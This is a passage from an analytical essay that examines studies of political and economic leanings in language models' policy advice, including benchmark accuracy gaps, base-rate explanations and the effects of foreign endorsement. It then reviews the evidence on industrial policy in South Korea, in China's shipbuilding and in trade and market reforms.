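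A more basic difficulty is that the two development models differ mainly over means. A Korean planner and a World Bank economist could give all seven outcomes the same weights and still disagree about whether a tariff on steel will raise growth. Chupilkin's scenarios settle that disagreement in advance by supplying the projections. (How well models predict such effects for themselves is a separate question.)

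### The same policy with a different backer

Chupilkin's 2026 experiment on foreign endorsements reverses the design by keeping the policy the same and changing only its foreign backer. Models rated a customs platform and a system for reporting cyber attacks. He deliberately kept both policies bland. The customs platform would not change any tariffs, and the reporting system would not change national security powers.

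The four models first answered with only a number from 0 to 100, then repeated the exercise with a justification of up to 100 words, for 640 ratings in all. The table gives the average rating over both policies, first without and then with a justification.

| Model | United States | European Union | China | Russia |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 80.5 → 82.2 | 78.6 → 82.5 | 66.6 → 70.2 | 63.2 → 65.7 |
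| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 72.0 → 72.0 | 72.0 → 72.0 | 54.5 → 53.9 | 56.9 → 49.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 85.0 → 85.0 | 83.0 → 81.2 | 49.9 → 69.2 | 36.2 → 52.2 |
| DeepSeek Chat | 85.2 → 74.8 | 83.5 → 74.5 | 84.8 → 61.5 | 81.0 → 47.8 |

Asking for a justification lowered DeepSeek's scores by about 10 points for American support, 23 for Chinese and 33 for Russian, but greatly raised Gemini's scores for Chinese and Russian support. The gap between the scores for American and Chinese support had ranged from 0.4 points for DeepSeek to 35 for Gemini. When a justification was requested, it was between 12 and 18 points for all four models.

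Merely asking DeepSeek to justify its scores seems to have made it mark the Chinese-backed policies down. The prompt asks for the score first and the justification second, so the model had presumably already written the score when it began giving its reasons. Chupilkin recommends testing models with and without a request for justification, and notes that the reasons a model writes may not be what produced its answer.

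Claude's response to Chinese support depended heavily on the subject of the policy. The cyber platform scored about 27 points lower with Chinese support than with American support, while the customs platform scored 8 points lower. The subject made much less difference for GPT-5. If Claude's pattern carries over to development projects, Chinese backing would lower its score for a mobile phone network far more than for a textile park, but nobody seems to have tested either.

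Every version of the policy in the experiment has a foreign backer, so we can't tell how much of each gap is a penalty for China and how much is a bonus for the United States. The written justifications suggest some of both. For example, DeepSeek wrote that American support made the customs platform more credible, while GPT-5 wrote that Chinese backing could create strategic dependence.

### Testing advice to a low-income country

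Neither experiment describes the country that needs the advice, although much of the economics of industrial policy is about which countries can use which tools. Fernandes and Reed, for instance, warn that skills programmes and help with reaching export markets require administrative capacity. The IMF (2025) finds that support can help a country catch up in an industry where firms become more efficient as they produce more. A useful scenario would therefore state the country's income, the size of its market, the competence of its civil service, the room in its budget, and whether the chosen industry has such learning effects.

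The model should also have to choose between two plans, because it could rate both equally. One plan might offer textile firms cheap state credit and temporary tariffs that end if the firms miss export targets. The other might lower tariffs, welcome foreign investors and leave lending to private banks. *Whose hotel does the AI recommend?* (2026) had models make a similar choice between hotels that differed in price, rating and other features, and measured how much each feature changed the probability that a model would pick a hotel. Its regression accounted for the order in which the options appeared, and the researchers chose twelve hypotheses in advance, which limits the temptation to report only the striking results.

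Some scenarios would give the two plans identical projections, so any preference could only come from the plans themselves. If a model picked the state-led plan 60 per cent of the time in these scenarios, and each extra percentage point of annual growth projected for the market-led plan lowered that share by 5 percentage points, the market-led plan would need 2 extra points of growth to be picked equally often. Expressing the lean in points of growth lets economists judge its size, and 2 points a year is a lot to give up.

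An average can also obscure good advice. A model might recommend the state-led plan 80 per cent of the time to a country with a capable civil service and 20 per cent of the time to a country without one. Its average would be 50 per cent, the same as for a model that chooses at random, even though it responded to the reason many economists give for caution. The World Bank's report, quoted in Conversable Economist's *industrial policy a policy menu* (2026), warns that powerful groups often lobby for policies that benefit them at a disproportionate cost to the government. To tell the two models apart, the regression needs interaction terms, which let the weight of one feature depend on another, and the hotel study included five of them.

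The projections should cover 20 years or more, include some bad outcomes, and come from a proper simulation of the economy. Mukashov, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *An agentic AI assistant for country-level economic modeling*, found that a general-purpose language model without such a simulation assumed linear effects and added political stories that the numbers did not support. It would therefore be worth also running every scenario without projections, since most real users would not supply any. If a model favours the state-led plan only when it has to make its own forecast, its lean comes from what it expects the plan to achieve rather than from how it values the results.

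Last, each plan should appear in four versions, backed by China, the United States, the World Bank, or no one. If a model marks down the state-led plan by the same amount in all four, the lower rating is due to the plan rather than the backer.

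## Do models predict policy effects more accurately when the evidence favours intervention?

Most models do, but the difference is weak evidence of ideology. *Ideological Bias in LLMs' Economic Causal Reasoning* tested how well 20 models predicted the results of published economic studies. On questions where supporters of markets and supporters of intervention expect different results, 17 of the 20 were more accurate when the study's result matched what supporters of intervention expect. But more than half of the studies had such results, and a model that simply predicted the more common result more often would show a similar gap. Few of the questions concern economic development.

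In his conjoint experiment, Chupilkin told the models what each policy would do. Here the models had to predict the effects themselves, and their predictions can be checked against published results.

### From journal articles to contested items

The questions come from *EconCausal* (Lee, Yun and colleagues, 2025), an earlier benchmark built by most of the same researchers. It draws on working papers from the US National Bureau of Economic Research that later appeared in one of five leading economics journals or three leading finance journals. GPT-5 mini read each paper three times and listed its cause-and-effect findings, and the researchers kept those that appeared in at least two of the lists. Three other models then checked the findings against the papers and removed 27.3 per cent of them, leaving 10,490 findings from 2,595 papers.

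Each finding consists of a cause, an outcome, a direction and a paragraph of up to 100 words on the setting. One finding, for example, concerns an American minimum wage rise from $4.25 to $5.05 an hour. The direction records whether the cause raised the outcome, lowered it, had no statistically significant effect, or had mixed effects. Three economics professors checked a sample of 206 findings and approved 86.6 per cent of those that had passed the models' check. They sometimes doubted that a finding was one of its paper's main claims, but rarely disputed its direction.

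To find the contested findings, the researchers showed each finding, without its result, to a GPT, a Claude, a Qwen and a Grok model. Each model predicted which direction of effect a supporter of active government would expect and which a supporter of free markets would expect. The researchers kept a finding if at least three of the four models gave different directions for the two supporters, and they chose its labels by majority vote. For example, a supporter of free markets would expect a minimum wage to reduce employment, while a supporter of active government would expect employment to stay steady or rise.

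This produced 1,056 contested items, about a tenth of the benchmark. Two economics professors reviewed 126 labelled findings, and one agreed with 93.6 per cent of the labels and the other with 98.4 per cent. The prompt included the paper's title, so the labelling was not completely blind. Titles often contain clues to the results, and a model may have memorised what a famous paper found.

For 178 of the contested items, the published result matched neither label, presumably most often because the study found no effect or a mixed one. The remaining 878 consist of 507 items where the result matched what the intervention side expected and 371 where it matched what the market side expected. (The first version of the study had only 751 such items, and the researchers later corrected it.)

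### Results for 20 models

The models under test read the setting, the cause and the outcome, and chose one of the four directions. The researchers used two measures to compare the sides:

accuracy gap = % correct on the 507 intervention items − % correct on the 371 market items

error-direction score = 100 × (errors toward intervention − errors toward the market) / all errors

GPT-5.2 was right on 74.4 per cent of the intervention items and 64.2 per cent of the market items, a gap of 10.2 points. Its error-direction score was only +0.8, meaning that about two more of its roughly 263 errors were toward intervention than toward the market. The two measures can differ this much because there are more intervention items, which give a model more chances to err toward the market.

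The table shows ten of the 20 models and the averages. "Closed" models are those whose developers do not release them for download.

| Model | Correct on intervention items | Correct on market items | Accuracy gap | Error-direction score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 8B | 75.5% | 55.3% | +20.3 | +16.9 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 75.5% | 58.2% | +17.3 | +12.5 |
| GPT-4o mini | 65.5% | 48.2% | +17.2 | +6.3 |
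| GPT-5.2 | 74.4% | 64.2% | +10.2 | +0.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 75.3% | 65.5% | +9.8 | +10.7 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 51.1% | 41.8% | +9.3 | −3.9 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 77.1% | 75.5% | +1.6 | −3.9 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 82.6% | 83.0% | −0.4 | −7.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 68.6% | 69.5% | −0.9 | −5.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 68.4% | 71.7% | −3.3 | −10.2 |
| Average of 13 closed models | 72.5% | 64.1% | +8.5 | +2.3 |
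| Average of 7 open models | 66.1% | 51.9% | +14.2 | +7.3 |

The gap is positive for every model except Gemini 3 Flash and the two larger Claude models. The error-direction score is positive for 15 of the 20 models.

The averages also vary much less than political compass scores. The researchers reran 16 of the models with six versions of the prompt, three times each. The average gap stayed between 7.4 and 9.6 points for closed models and between 12.9 and 14.6 for open ones.

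### A guesser with no opinions

Of the 878 published results, 57.7 per cent favour intervention. Of the models' predictions that favoured one side or the other, 59.5 per cent on average favoured intervention. The researchers note that the two figures are close but don't work out what this means for the accuracy gap.

A guesser that never reads the questions could pick the intervention answer to each item with a probability of 59.5 per cent and the market answer otherwise. On average, it would score as follows.

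| | 507 intervention items | 371 market items |
|---|---|---|
| Picks the intervention answer | 302 right | 221 wrong |
| Picks the market answer | 205 wrong | 150 right |

The guesser is right on 59.5 per cent of the intervention items and 40.5 per cent of the market items, a gap of 19 points. Only one of the 20 models, Qwen 3 8B, has a larger gap. If the guesser picks the intervention answer with probability *p*, its gap is 2*p* − 1, whatever the questions are about. A gap of this size can therefore arise without any opinion on minimum wages or other policies.

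Real models know some of the answers, which narrows the gap. If a model knows the answer to a share *k* of the items and guesses on the rest, then

accuracy gap = (1 − *k*) × (2*p* − 1)

The closed models' accuracy averages 68.3 per cent over the two kinds of item. A model would score this if it reliably answered 37 per cent of the items correctly and guessed the rest. If it guessed "intervention" at the base rate (the 57.7 per cent of results that favour intervention), its accuracy gap between the two kinds would be about 0.63 × 0.155, or 10 points, compared with a measured 8.5. The same calculation for the open models gives about 13 points, compared with a measured 14.2. Models also sometimes answer "no effect" or "mixed", which would lower both estimates by a few points, but the base rate could still account for most of the gap without any ideology.

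The error-direction score is a better test, because a guesser that matches the base rate scores zero on it. By this measure, the closed models as a group have hardly any tilt beyond what the published results would justify. Among individual models, Qwen 3 8B and Llama 3.3 70B make noticeably more errors toward intervention, while Claude Opus 4.6 makes more toward the market.

The original reading could still be right, because the models were not given the base rate. A fixed preference for intervention might match this collection of studies by chance, and it would mislead users on subjects where the evidence mostly favours markets. Researchers could test for this by having each model assign a probability to each answer. If the probabilities reflect the evidence in each subfield, intervention answers rated 70 per cent likely should be right about 70 per cent of the time in all of them. If the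 model has a fixed preference, those answers should be right less often in subfields where the market side is usually correct.

It would also help to know whether people show the same gap, but nobody seems to have given economists the contested items. Lee and colleagues had three economists answer a few questions from the main benchmark. On the economics questions, they were right 35.6 per cent of the time, compared with 55.8 per cent for closed models. The sample is tiny, but economists evidently have to guess too.

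### Do the researchers' checks rule this out?

The market items might be harder, which could explain the gap. To check this, the researchers had GPT-5 mini rate every item's difficulty from 1 to 5, then paired intervention and market items from the same subfield with the same rating. In the first version of the study, which had 287 pairs, this reduced the average gap only from 11.5 to 10.6 points. The corrected version has 352 pairs.

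Matching controls for difficulty but not for the base rate. The guesser does equally well on easy and hard items, so its gap would stay the same. Matching also makes the error-direction score less useful. Half of the matched items favour intervention, but the models have no information about that split. A guesser that still picked the intervention answer 57.7 per cent of the time would score about +15 instead of zero.

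The researchers also ran a regression on all 17,560 answers, controlling for the model, subfield and difficulty, and then added a control for the direction of the published result. This control is useful because models find some directions much easier than others. On the economics questions in the full benchmark, Lee and colleagues found that 19 models recognised 80 per cent of increases, 66 per cent of decreases and only 18 per cent of the cases with no significant effect. If supporters of markets more often expect a policy to have no effect, the models' difficulty in recognising such cases would be enough to create a gap in accuracy.

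The control explained little of the intervention advantage. It reduced the regression's estimate of that advantage by 10.7 per cent, and the odds of a correct answer were still about 1.5 times as high on intervention items. But a model that simply guessed intervention more often would show the same kind of advantage, because none of these controls changes how often a model picks each side.

### One example in the prompt

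The researchers then put one related finding, with its result, before the question. This example supported the intervention side, supported the market side, or was uncontested. They conclude that a single example does not remove the asymmetry, but their averages suggest that it does.

| Example before the question | Gap, closed models | Gap, open models |
|---|---|---|
| None | +8.5 | +14.2 |
| An uncontested finding | +1.8 | +1.1 |
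| A finding that favours intervention | +0.6 | +1.9 |
| A finding that favours the market | −3.0 | −1.7 |

With any of the three kinds of example, the average gap almost disappears or reverses slightly, mainly because the models become less accurate on the intervention items. Even an example that favours intervention lowers the closed models' accuracy on those items from 72.5 to 67.5 per cent.

It isn't clear that the examples caused this. The researchers could use only items for which they had a suitably similar finding, and they don't report results for those items without an example, so the gap might have been small to begin with. Either way, the experiment only weakly supports the claim that the tilt persists whatever the prompt contains.

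### Before and after instruction tuning

The comparison of two Qwen models before and after instruction tuning is better evidence of a lean. Before that tuning they are base models, meaning they have only been pretrained.

| Model | Version | Correct on all contested items | Accuracy gap | Error-direction score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 14B | Base | 44.3% | +11.5 | −2.0 |
| Qwen 3 14B | Instruction-tuned | 52.2% | +16.4 | +9.6 |
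| Qwen 3 8B | Base | 46.3% | +9.9 | +1.9 |
| Qwen 3 8B | Instruction-tuned | 57.5% | +20.3 | +16.9 |

The base models already have an accuracy gap, and the researchers suggest that part of the tilt comes from pretraining. But the base models' error-direction scores are close to zero, which is also what guessing at the base rate would produce. The models may have learned little more from pretraining than which results economists usually publish.

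Instruction tuning made both models more accurate, but it also widened the gap and moved their errors clearly toward intervention. The base rate doesn't explain this change, because more accurate models guess less often, which should have narrowed the gap. Bladon also found that geopolitical bias came from the training that follows pretraining, the stage that includes instruction tuning.

However, both models come from Alibaba, and other developers tune their models differently. The three models with no intervention advantage were also tuned. Tuning also teaches a model to choose among answer options, which could change how often it picks each one for reasons unrelated to economics.

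### Why newer models are closer to even

Most of the earlier models in the study are clearly more accurate when the evidence favours intervention, while several of the most recent ones are about as accurate either way. Developers may have tuned the newer models differently, but these models may also have memorised more of the papers.

Lee and colleagues tested whether models could identify the source papers of 68 findings from the main benchmark, given only the setting, the cause and the outcome. Gemini 3 Flash correctly named the title, an author and the journal for 58.8 per cent of the findings, Claude Opus 4.6 for 26.5 per cent, Claude Sonnet 4.6 for 22.1 per cent and GPT-4o mini for 1.5 per cent. Of the seventeen models in both studies, the three that identified the most papers are also the three with no intervention advantage.

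This fits the idea that models guess toward intervention only when they don't know the result. However, within each model, naming the paper was not reliably linked to predicting its result correctly. Memory could also only reduce a model's tilt to zero, yet the errors of all three models lean toward the market, so something else must have caused this, possibly tuning.

### What journals publish

The 57.7 per cent figure comes from results published in eight journals, and the share among all policies could be different. Journals tend to prefer studies that find an effect. Supporters of markets often expect government programmes to achieve little, so studies that confirm this expectation may go unpublished. In that case, the published record makes intervention look more effective than it is.

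Publication selection can also favour findings against intervention, because surprising results are easier to publish and a harmful side effect of a popular programme is surprising. Which of the two selection effects is larger probably differs between subfields.

If the true share were 50 per cent, a model that had learned 57.7 per cent from the journals would reflect the literature accurately but give a ministry too favourable a view of intervention. The cause would be the journals' choice of what to publish, not political bias in the model. The researchers raise the possibility of such selection, but they can't test for it with their data because the correct answers come from the same journals. Doucouliagos and Paldam looked for publication bias in the research on aid by comparing precise estimates with imprecise ones. That method can't be applied to the benchmark, which records only the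 direction of each effect and not its size or standard error.

### Economists' opinions as another yardstick

*Silicon Experts* (Gürdal and Torul, 2026) measures models against economists' opinions rather than published research. The Clark Center at the University of Chicago asks panels of prominent economists whether they agree with statements about policy. Gürdal and Torul gave 885 of these statements to 15 models and compared their answers with those of 179 economists.

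Each model's answers were compared with those of two groups of economists on the same statements. One group came from the University of Chicago and the Hoover Institution, which have a reputation for favouring markets, and the other came from Harvard, MIT and Berkeley, which have a more interventionist reputation. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was 3.8 percentage points more likely to agree with the market-oriented group than with economists from elsewhere, and 1.9 points more likely to agree with the interventionist group. GPT-5.2 agreed with both groups about equally. Ten of the 15 models agreed more with the market-oriented group, though the differences were small.

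The models' written reasons leaned the other way, towards intervention. Gürdal and Torul had Claude imitate the interventionist economist Daron Acemoglu and the market-oriented economist John Cochrane. On the 346 statements where the two imitations clearly disagreed, the reasons given by 14 of the 15 models were closer on average to the imitation of Acemoglu. This is weaker evidence than the votes, because the imitations may not match what either man thinks, and Claude was also one of the 15 models tested.

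The models lean slightly toward markets when they vote and toward intervention when they give reasons, so it is unlikely that one strong ideology explains all their answers. They also departed further from the economists' most common answer on statements that divided the economists. Answers about disputed policies are therefore likely to be less reliable, whichever side they favour. Only 30 of the 885 statements concerned development.

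### How much of this concerns development?

Economists label their papers with codes from the American Economic Association's *JEL Classification System / EconLit Subject Descriptors*. The contested-item study used these codes to sort items into seven subfields: taxation, health care, education, welfare, labour, financial regulation and trade. In the first version, the gap was widest in health care (20.9 points) and welfare (18.0 points).

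Trade is the closest of the seven to the debate over development models, and its gap was only +1.0. But it has just 38 items, so if they divide about evenly between the two sides, a single item changes the accuracy on its side by around 5 points. The result is compatible with no lean on trade or a fairly large one in either direction.

The table shows where the subjects most relevant to development end up.

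| Subject | Code | Subfield in the study |
|---|---|---|
| Trade policy | F13 | trade |
| Business taxes and subsidies | H25 | taxation |
| Banks | G21 | financial regulation |
| Infrastructure and public investment | H54 | welfare |
| Industrial policy | L52, O25 | none |
| Economic development and development planning | O1, O2 | none |
| Foreign aid | F35 | none |
| Public enterprises and privatisation | L32, L33 | none |

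Most papers have several codes, and the researchers assigned each item to the subfield with the most codes. A study of industrial policy with two trade codes would therefore count as trade. A leftover category called "other" contains 201 contested items, which the researchers included in the overall gap but left out of the subfield comparison. Some of these may well concern industrial policy or aid, but the researchers report no separate result for them.

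The prompt for the labelling models described a supporter of intervention as someone who favours redistribution, regulation, labour protections, public services and social insurance. That description fits a Scandinavian social democrat well, but not a Korean planner, whose government held down wages and lent to conglomerates. Even if models were shown to lean toward intervention on these items, they would mostly be leaning toward the welfare state.

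A version of this test for development is feasible. Lee and colleagues' main test sample includes 208 questions coded as development, innovation or growth. On these, 19 models averaged 68.1 per cent accuracy, about the same as on economics questions overall. Economists could relabel the relevant questions by what supporters of state-led and market-led development would each expect. They would also have to report the base rate for each subject, since the evidence on tariffs may favour a different side from the evidence on export subsidies.

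Advice on development often requires judging whether a result from one country applies in another. Lee and colleagues tested how well language models do this, using 415 pairs of related studies. One pair examined whether subsidies increase insurance take-up, with one study set in China's Jiangxi province and the other in an American insurance exchange. The models were given the result of one study and had to predict the result of the other. They were right 87.7 per cent of the time when the two results had the same direction. When the directions differed, they were right only 44.3 per cent of the time, compared with 55.8 per cent when they weren't given the other study. A model given evidence that tariffs helped South Korean industry may therefore be too likely to predict that they will help Ethiopia's, even if it has no general bias toward state intervention.

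## What does the evidence on industrial policy support?

An answer about industrial policy is slanted only if it departs from the evidence, which supports fairly narrow conclusions. Governments have sometimes built industries that private investors would have built much later or not at all. It is less clear that this made their countries much richer. Most attempts to industrialise behind high tariffs have failed. Countries have usually grown faster after opening to trade, but the results of wider market reforms have varied widely.

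### When intervention makes sense

The case for industrial policy begins with investments that would be worthwhile for a country as a whole but unprofitable for the firm that makes them.

New producers have high costs, which fall as they gain experience. Suppose a country makes steel for $120 a tonne while imports cost $100. If costs fall by 10 per cent each time total past output doubles, its producers catch up once that total reaches about 3.3 times its starting level. If costs fall by only 2 per cent with each doubling, the total has to reach about 520 times that level. The IMF used a fuller model of this kind and found that the outcome depends on how fast firms learn, how far behind they start and how large their market is. Governments can seldom know these things in advance.

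Fast learning alone doesn't justify a subsidy, because a firm that keeps what it learns to itself can borrow to cover its early losses and repay the loan from later profits. The case for a subsidy holds when knowledge spreads to other firms, for instance when trained workers move to rivals or the first firm proves that the business is viable. These spillovers are easy to claim but hard to measure, and Fernandes and Reed quote the trade economist Jagdish Bhagwati, who called them "the first refuge of the scoundrels". Even when knowledge does spread, the later gains must exceed the cost of the support.

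Firms may also delay investing until other firms invest. A textile mill needs reliable power, but a power company has little reason to build a line to a site with no customers. A government can solve this by bringing investors together in an industrial park. This argument holds only if the investments depend on each other. A car maker that can import steel, for example, doesn't need to wait for a local steel mill. Fernandes and Reed suggest testing whether the park can cover its running costs from what it charges its users. Ethiopia's nine publicly owned parks cost more than 1 billion dollars and might need two decades of rapid growth to earn a positive return.

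The third argument concerns credit. State lending helps if private lenders are turning down profitable projects and wastes money if those projects are bad, but it can be hard to tell which they are. In 1969 the World Bank helped block a Korean steel mill because it thought the country had no comparative advantage in steel, meaning that Korea would do better to make other things and import its steel. Korea got the money from Japan instead, and the company it founded became one of the world's largest steelmakers.

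### When it backfires

Officials usually know less about an industry than the firms in it do. This matters most when officials choose individual firms or set detailed production targets, and less when they support a whole industry and require its firms to export, because their sales abroad then show which firms are competitive.

Firms also lobby for support they don't need and try to keep support that has stopped working. The danger is greatest when support comes without conditions or review. Conditions help only if the government can enforce them against powerful companies, which many governments can't.

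The risk that other countries will retaliate is a much better argument against subsidies in China or the United States than in a small economy like Rwanda. Subsidies in a small economy barely affect world prices, so trading partners have little reason to respond. World Trade Organization rules ban outright only subsidies that depend on exporting or on using local inputs, and the least developed countries are exempt from the ban on export subsidies.

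### What the World Bank concluded in 1993

In *The East Asian Miracle*, the World Bank argued against promoting particular industries but made a partial exception for northeast Asia. It accepted that some interventions there had raised exports and growth, but attributed this to unusual circumstances: well-educated populations, high savings, low inequality, and officials who could set and monitor performance targets. The Bank doubted that other countries could do the same.

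Some of the evidence from that time now looks weak. Fernandes and Reed cite a 1990 study by Dollar and Sokoloff, who found that productivity (output for a given amount of labour and capital) grew by 3.3 per cent a year in South Korea's heavy industries between 1963 and 1979, compared with more than 7 per cent in light and medium industries. But Korea's drive to build heavy industry began only in 1973, ten years into that period, and the period ended before most of the benefits could appear.

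The economist Alice Amsden, who wrote a history of Korean industrialisation, accused the Bank of ignoring classic works on the subject. The Bank has since changed its advice, but some critics are still dissatisfied. ITIF, an American think tank that favours industrial policy, complains in *World Bank, Where's Your Industrial Policy Mea Culpa?* that the Bank never admits the earlier error in its 2026 report.

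### South Korea's heavy industry drive

The best modern evidence for intervention comes from *Manufacturing Revolutions* (Lane, 2025), which studies South Korea's industrial drive from 1973 to 1979. Park Chung Hee's government targeted steel, other metals, shipbuilding, machinery, electronics and petrochemicals, mainly through subsidised credit. These "policy loans" made up half of all domestic lending, and their interest rates were about 5 percentage points below ordinary ones.

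Lane used difference-in-differences to compare targeted with untargeted Korean manufacturing industries from 1967 to 1986. If output had doubled in untargeted industries and quadrupled in targeted ones, for example, targeted output would have grown by a factor of 4/2 = 2 relative to untargeted output, and the estimated effect would be 100 per cent. This estimate is right only if the two groups would have grown equally fast without the policy, so Lane checked that they had followed similar paths before 1973. He also compared Korean industries with the same industries abroad, in case steel or electronics was booming everywhere.

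Lane found that output in the targeted industries rose by more than 100 per cent relative to non-targeted industries, and output per worker by more than 15 per cent. The targeted industries were also 10 percentage points more likely to become export specialities. These gains lasted after the government cut back its lending in 1979, and some became visible only then. Industries that bought many of their inputs from the targeted ones also grew faster. Their prices fell, though they may have started falling before the drive. He found no sign that the policy had deprived other industries of investment.

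He didn't measure what the drive cost or whether it made the country richer. Choi and Levchenko (2025), whose work Fernandes and Reed summarise, studied the second question with data up to 33 years after the subsidies ended. They estimate that South Korea's GDP is about 3 per cent higher than it would have been without the drive, and that two thirds of the benefit came after the first decade. The loan subsidies cost about 0.4 per cent of GDP a year, or 2.4 per cent in all, so on these figures the benefit was many times the cost.

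Yet an economy growing at 7 per cent a year gains 3 per cent in about five months. A gain of that size can't explain most of Korea's rise, unless the drive also had effects that the model leaves out. Kim and colleagues (2021) found that much of the credit went to less productive plants, so a better-run programme might have achieved more. Miron and Aldighieri (2021) argue that Korea would have grown even faster if it had opened its capital market to every firm instead of a few favoured ones. Choi and Levchenko didn't compare the drive with that alternative.

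### China's shipyards

China's share of the world shipbuilding market rose from 14 per cent in 2003 to 53 per cent in 2009. In *Industrial Policy*, Barwick, Kalouptsidi and Zahur (2024) estimated what the government paid for this increase and what it got back.

Many of the subsidies were hidden, so the researchers had to infer them. They estimated each shipyard's costs from the number of ships it chose to build at a given price, using quarterly data on yards in China, Japan and South Korea from 1998 to 2014. After 2006, Chinese yards behaved as if their cost per ship had suddenly fallen by 13 to 20 per cent, which the researchers attribute to production subsidies. They also estimated subsidies for investment and for opening new yards. All three kinds totalled 91 billion dollars between 2006 and 2013, and 69 per cent of that was for opening new yards.

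They then simulated the industry without the subsidies. About 70 per cent of the extra Chinese output had replaced production at other countries' yards. Each dollar of subsidy raised the lifetime profits of Chinese shipbuilders by only 18 cents. Much of the money drew in small, inefficient yards, and foreign shipowners got most of the benefit of cheaper ships. Production and investment subsidies would have returned 70 cents per dollar in a slump and 38 cents in a boom. Supporting only the most productive firms would have returned 71 cents.

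The government drew up a "white list" of favoured firms after the financial crisis. But Barwick, Kalouptsidi and Zahur (2019) reported in an earlier article, *Industrial policy*, that the list did not include the most efficient firms. This directly supports the argument about poor information.

Profits are a narrow measure of success. The researchers estimate that cheaper shipping raised China's yearly trade by 144 billion dollars, and some of the yards also built warships. However, the increase in trade doesn't measure the gain in income, and the value of a larger navy is hard to estimate.

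The Chinese programme would look like a great success if judged only by output, and Lane's main results are also about output, productivity and exports. The estimates of national benefit differ partly because Korean firms seem to have learned more than Chinese firms. Lane found signs that experience lowered costs in Korea's targeted industries and that knowledge spread between plants. Barwick and colleagues found little learning in China, perhaps because bulk carriers were already a mature technology.

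In the full shipbuilding study, *Industrial Policy Implementation*, Barwick and colleagues conclude that a shorter programme would have done less damage. Fernandes and Reed warn that governments can end support before its benefits appear. Learning may also explain this apparent conflict, because a long programme makes sense only while firms are still learning.

### Industrialising behind tariffs

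From the 1950s, many governments in Latin America, Africa and South Asia tried to replace imports with domestic products, a strategy called import substitution. Fernandes and Reed write that it usually failed, and more recent tariffs have often failed too. Argentina raised tariffs on electronics in the early 2000s, which led to inefficient assembly plants that made expensive, poor-quality televisions and phones. Colombia's 2022 textile tariffs raised neither employment nor output per worker, and revenue from them fell because importers falsified invoices or sent goods through neighbouring countries.

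A few protected industries have succeeded. American tinplate makers became competitive behind a tariff in the late nineteenth century, but their prices took 20 years to match British ones, and American buyers paid the difference. American steel rail makers had abundant raw materials, a huge home market and powerful customers who kept pressure on them. Few poor countries today could offer an infant industry all three.

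This record doesn't show that tariffs must fail. South Korea also had tariffs, but kept them lower on imported machinery so that its factories could buy equipment cheaply. Its government required firms to meet performance conditions in return for support, which Latin American programmes generally didn't do. Latin American incomes also grew faster in the decades of high tariffs than in the two decades after 1980, although the debt crisis explains much of the later slump.

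### The record of market reforms

Wacziarg and Welch (2008) compared growth before and after countries opened to trade between 1950 and 1998. Annual growth was on average about 1.5 percentage points higher afterwards, but the change differed widely between countries. Countries often open to trade while they are also ending high inflation or recovering from a crisis, so trade may not explain all of the increase.

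Grier and Grier (2021) studied 49 cases of broad and lasting market reform of the kind in Williamson's ten points. They estimate that after ten years the reforming countries were about 16 per cent richer than they would have been without reform. This effect is larger than the 3 per cent estimated for Korea's heavy industry drive, but the comparison is unfair to industrial policy because the drive covered six groups of industries, while the reforms changed whole economies. Governments that sustain reform for years may also govern better in other ways.

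William Easterly published evidence in 2001 that was awkward for reformers. Income per person in the median developing country grew by 2.5 per cent a year between 1960 and 1979 but did not grow between 1980 and 1998, although policies had improved on the usual measures. He suggested that higher world interest rates and slower growth in rich countries were partly responsible. In 2019, using newer data, he found that growth had recovered as governments abandoned the worst policies, such as very high inflation. A language model that cites only the figures up to 1998 leaves out this recovery.

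### Where economists stand now

Opinion has moved toward industrial policy, though not as far as some headlines suggest. In their review, Juhász, Lane and Rodrik concluded that older studies mostly reported correlations, and that recent studies with better methods are more favourable to industrial policy on the whole. They also stress that effects depend on context. Two of the three have a stake in the argument, since Lane carried out the Korean study and Rodrik has long defended industrial policy.

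Fernandes and Reed now think that every country should consider industrial policy, but they recommend starting with industrial parks, training and help in reaching export markets. They regard tariffs and subsidies as a last resort. They cite estimates that the gains from exploiting spillovers between industries range from 0.59 to 2.06 per cent of GDP. These estimates come from models of well-designed policy, so a badly run programme could easily do worse.

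The IMF is more cautious. It found that recent support is associated with only small improvements in the industries that receive it. Its simulations suggest that poorly aimed subsidies can lower a country's overall productivity by drawing workers and capital away from more productive industries.

Industrial policy still has firm opponents. *Questioning Industrial Policy*, from the Cato Institute, an American think tank that supports free markets, argues that people exaggerate the successes of Japan, South Korea and Taiwan.

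Polls of economists show strong agreement on some narrower questions. The Clark Center polled 44 prominent American economists in 2024. The Cato Institute's *Economists' Damning Verdict on Both Presidential Candidates' Pricing Policies* reports that 95 per cent agreed that consumers in the country imposing a tariff bear a substantial part of its cost. Another poll, listed on the Kent Clark Center's *US Economic Experts Panel*, asked whether doubling tariffs on Chinese solar components would substantially increase American clean-technology employment.

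Someone could agree with the majority on both questions and still support subsidised loans to exporters in Rwanda. The panel consists of professors at American universities, and Gürdal and Torul found that few of the centre's statements concern development. These polls are therefore good evidence of agreement about who pays for tariffs, but weak evidence about which development model economists prefer.

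### Why the dispute continues

Only a few economies have gone from poverty to wealth since 1950, and they did many things at once. South Korea had land reform, rising school enrolment, high savings, American aid and an export drive as well as subsidised steel. With so few cases, economists can't separate the effect of each factor.

Comparing industries within a country gives researchers more cases, but governments don't choose industries at random. Suppose planners pick industries that would have tripled their output anyway, while the rest of manufacturing doubles. If the chosen industries then quadruple their output, the policy raised it by 33 per cent (4/3), but a simple comparison with the rest of manufacturing gives 100 per cent (4/2). The opposite error occurs when governments support failing industries, because the policy looks useless even if it slowed the decline.

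Korea's industrial drive is a better test than most because fear of North Korea influenced both its timing and its choice of industries. But planners also used Japan's earlier plans to judge which industries were within reach, so they may have chosen ones that were likely to do well anyway.

Even a perfect study of Korea would not show whether Ethiopia or Rwanda could repeat its success. Korea's government exempted exporters in the targeted industries from its limits on foreign borrowing and its tariffs on machinery, which cost the budget little. Most countries today have fewer such restrictions to lift, so they would have to pay for grants or tax credits instead. Lane thinks success probably also depends on a capable bureaucracy and on leaders with a political interest in making the policy work. Richer countries are now raising trade barriers, and factories need fewer workers than they did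 in 1973.

Some policies have worked in very different places. Romania exempted software engineers from income tax, which helped it become a centre of the software industry. The benefits of Brazil's public agricultural research were 17 times its cost, by one estimate. But neither programme resembles Korea's, so their success is weak evidence for building a steel industry.

### Twelve claims to check an answer against

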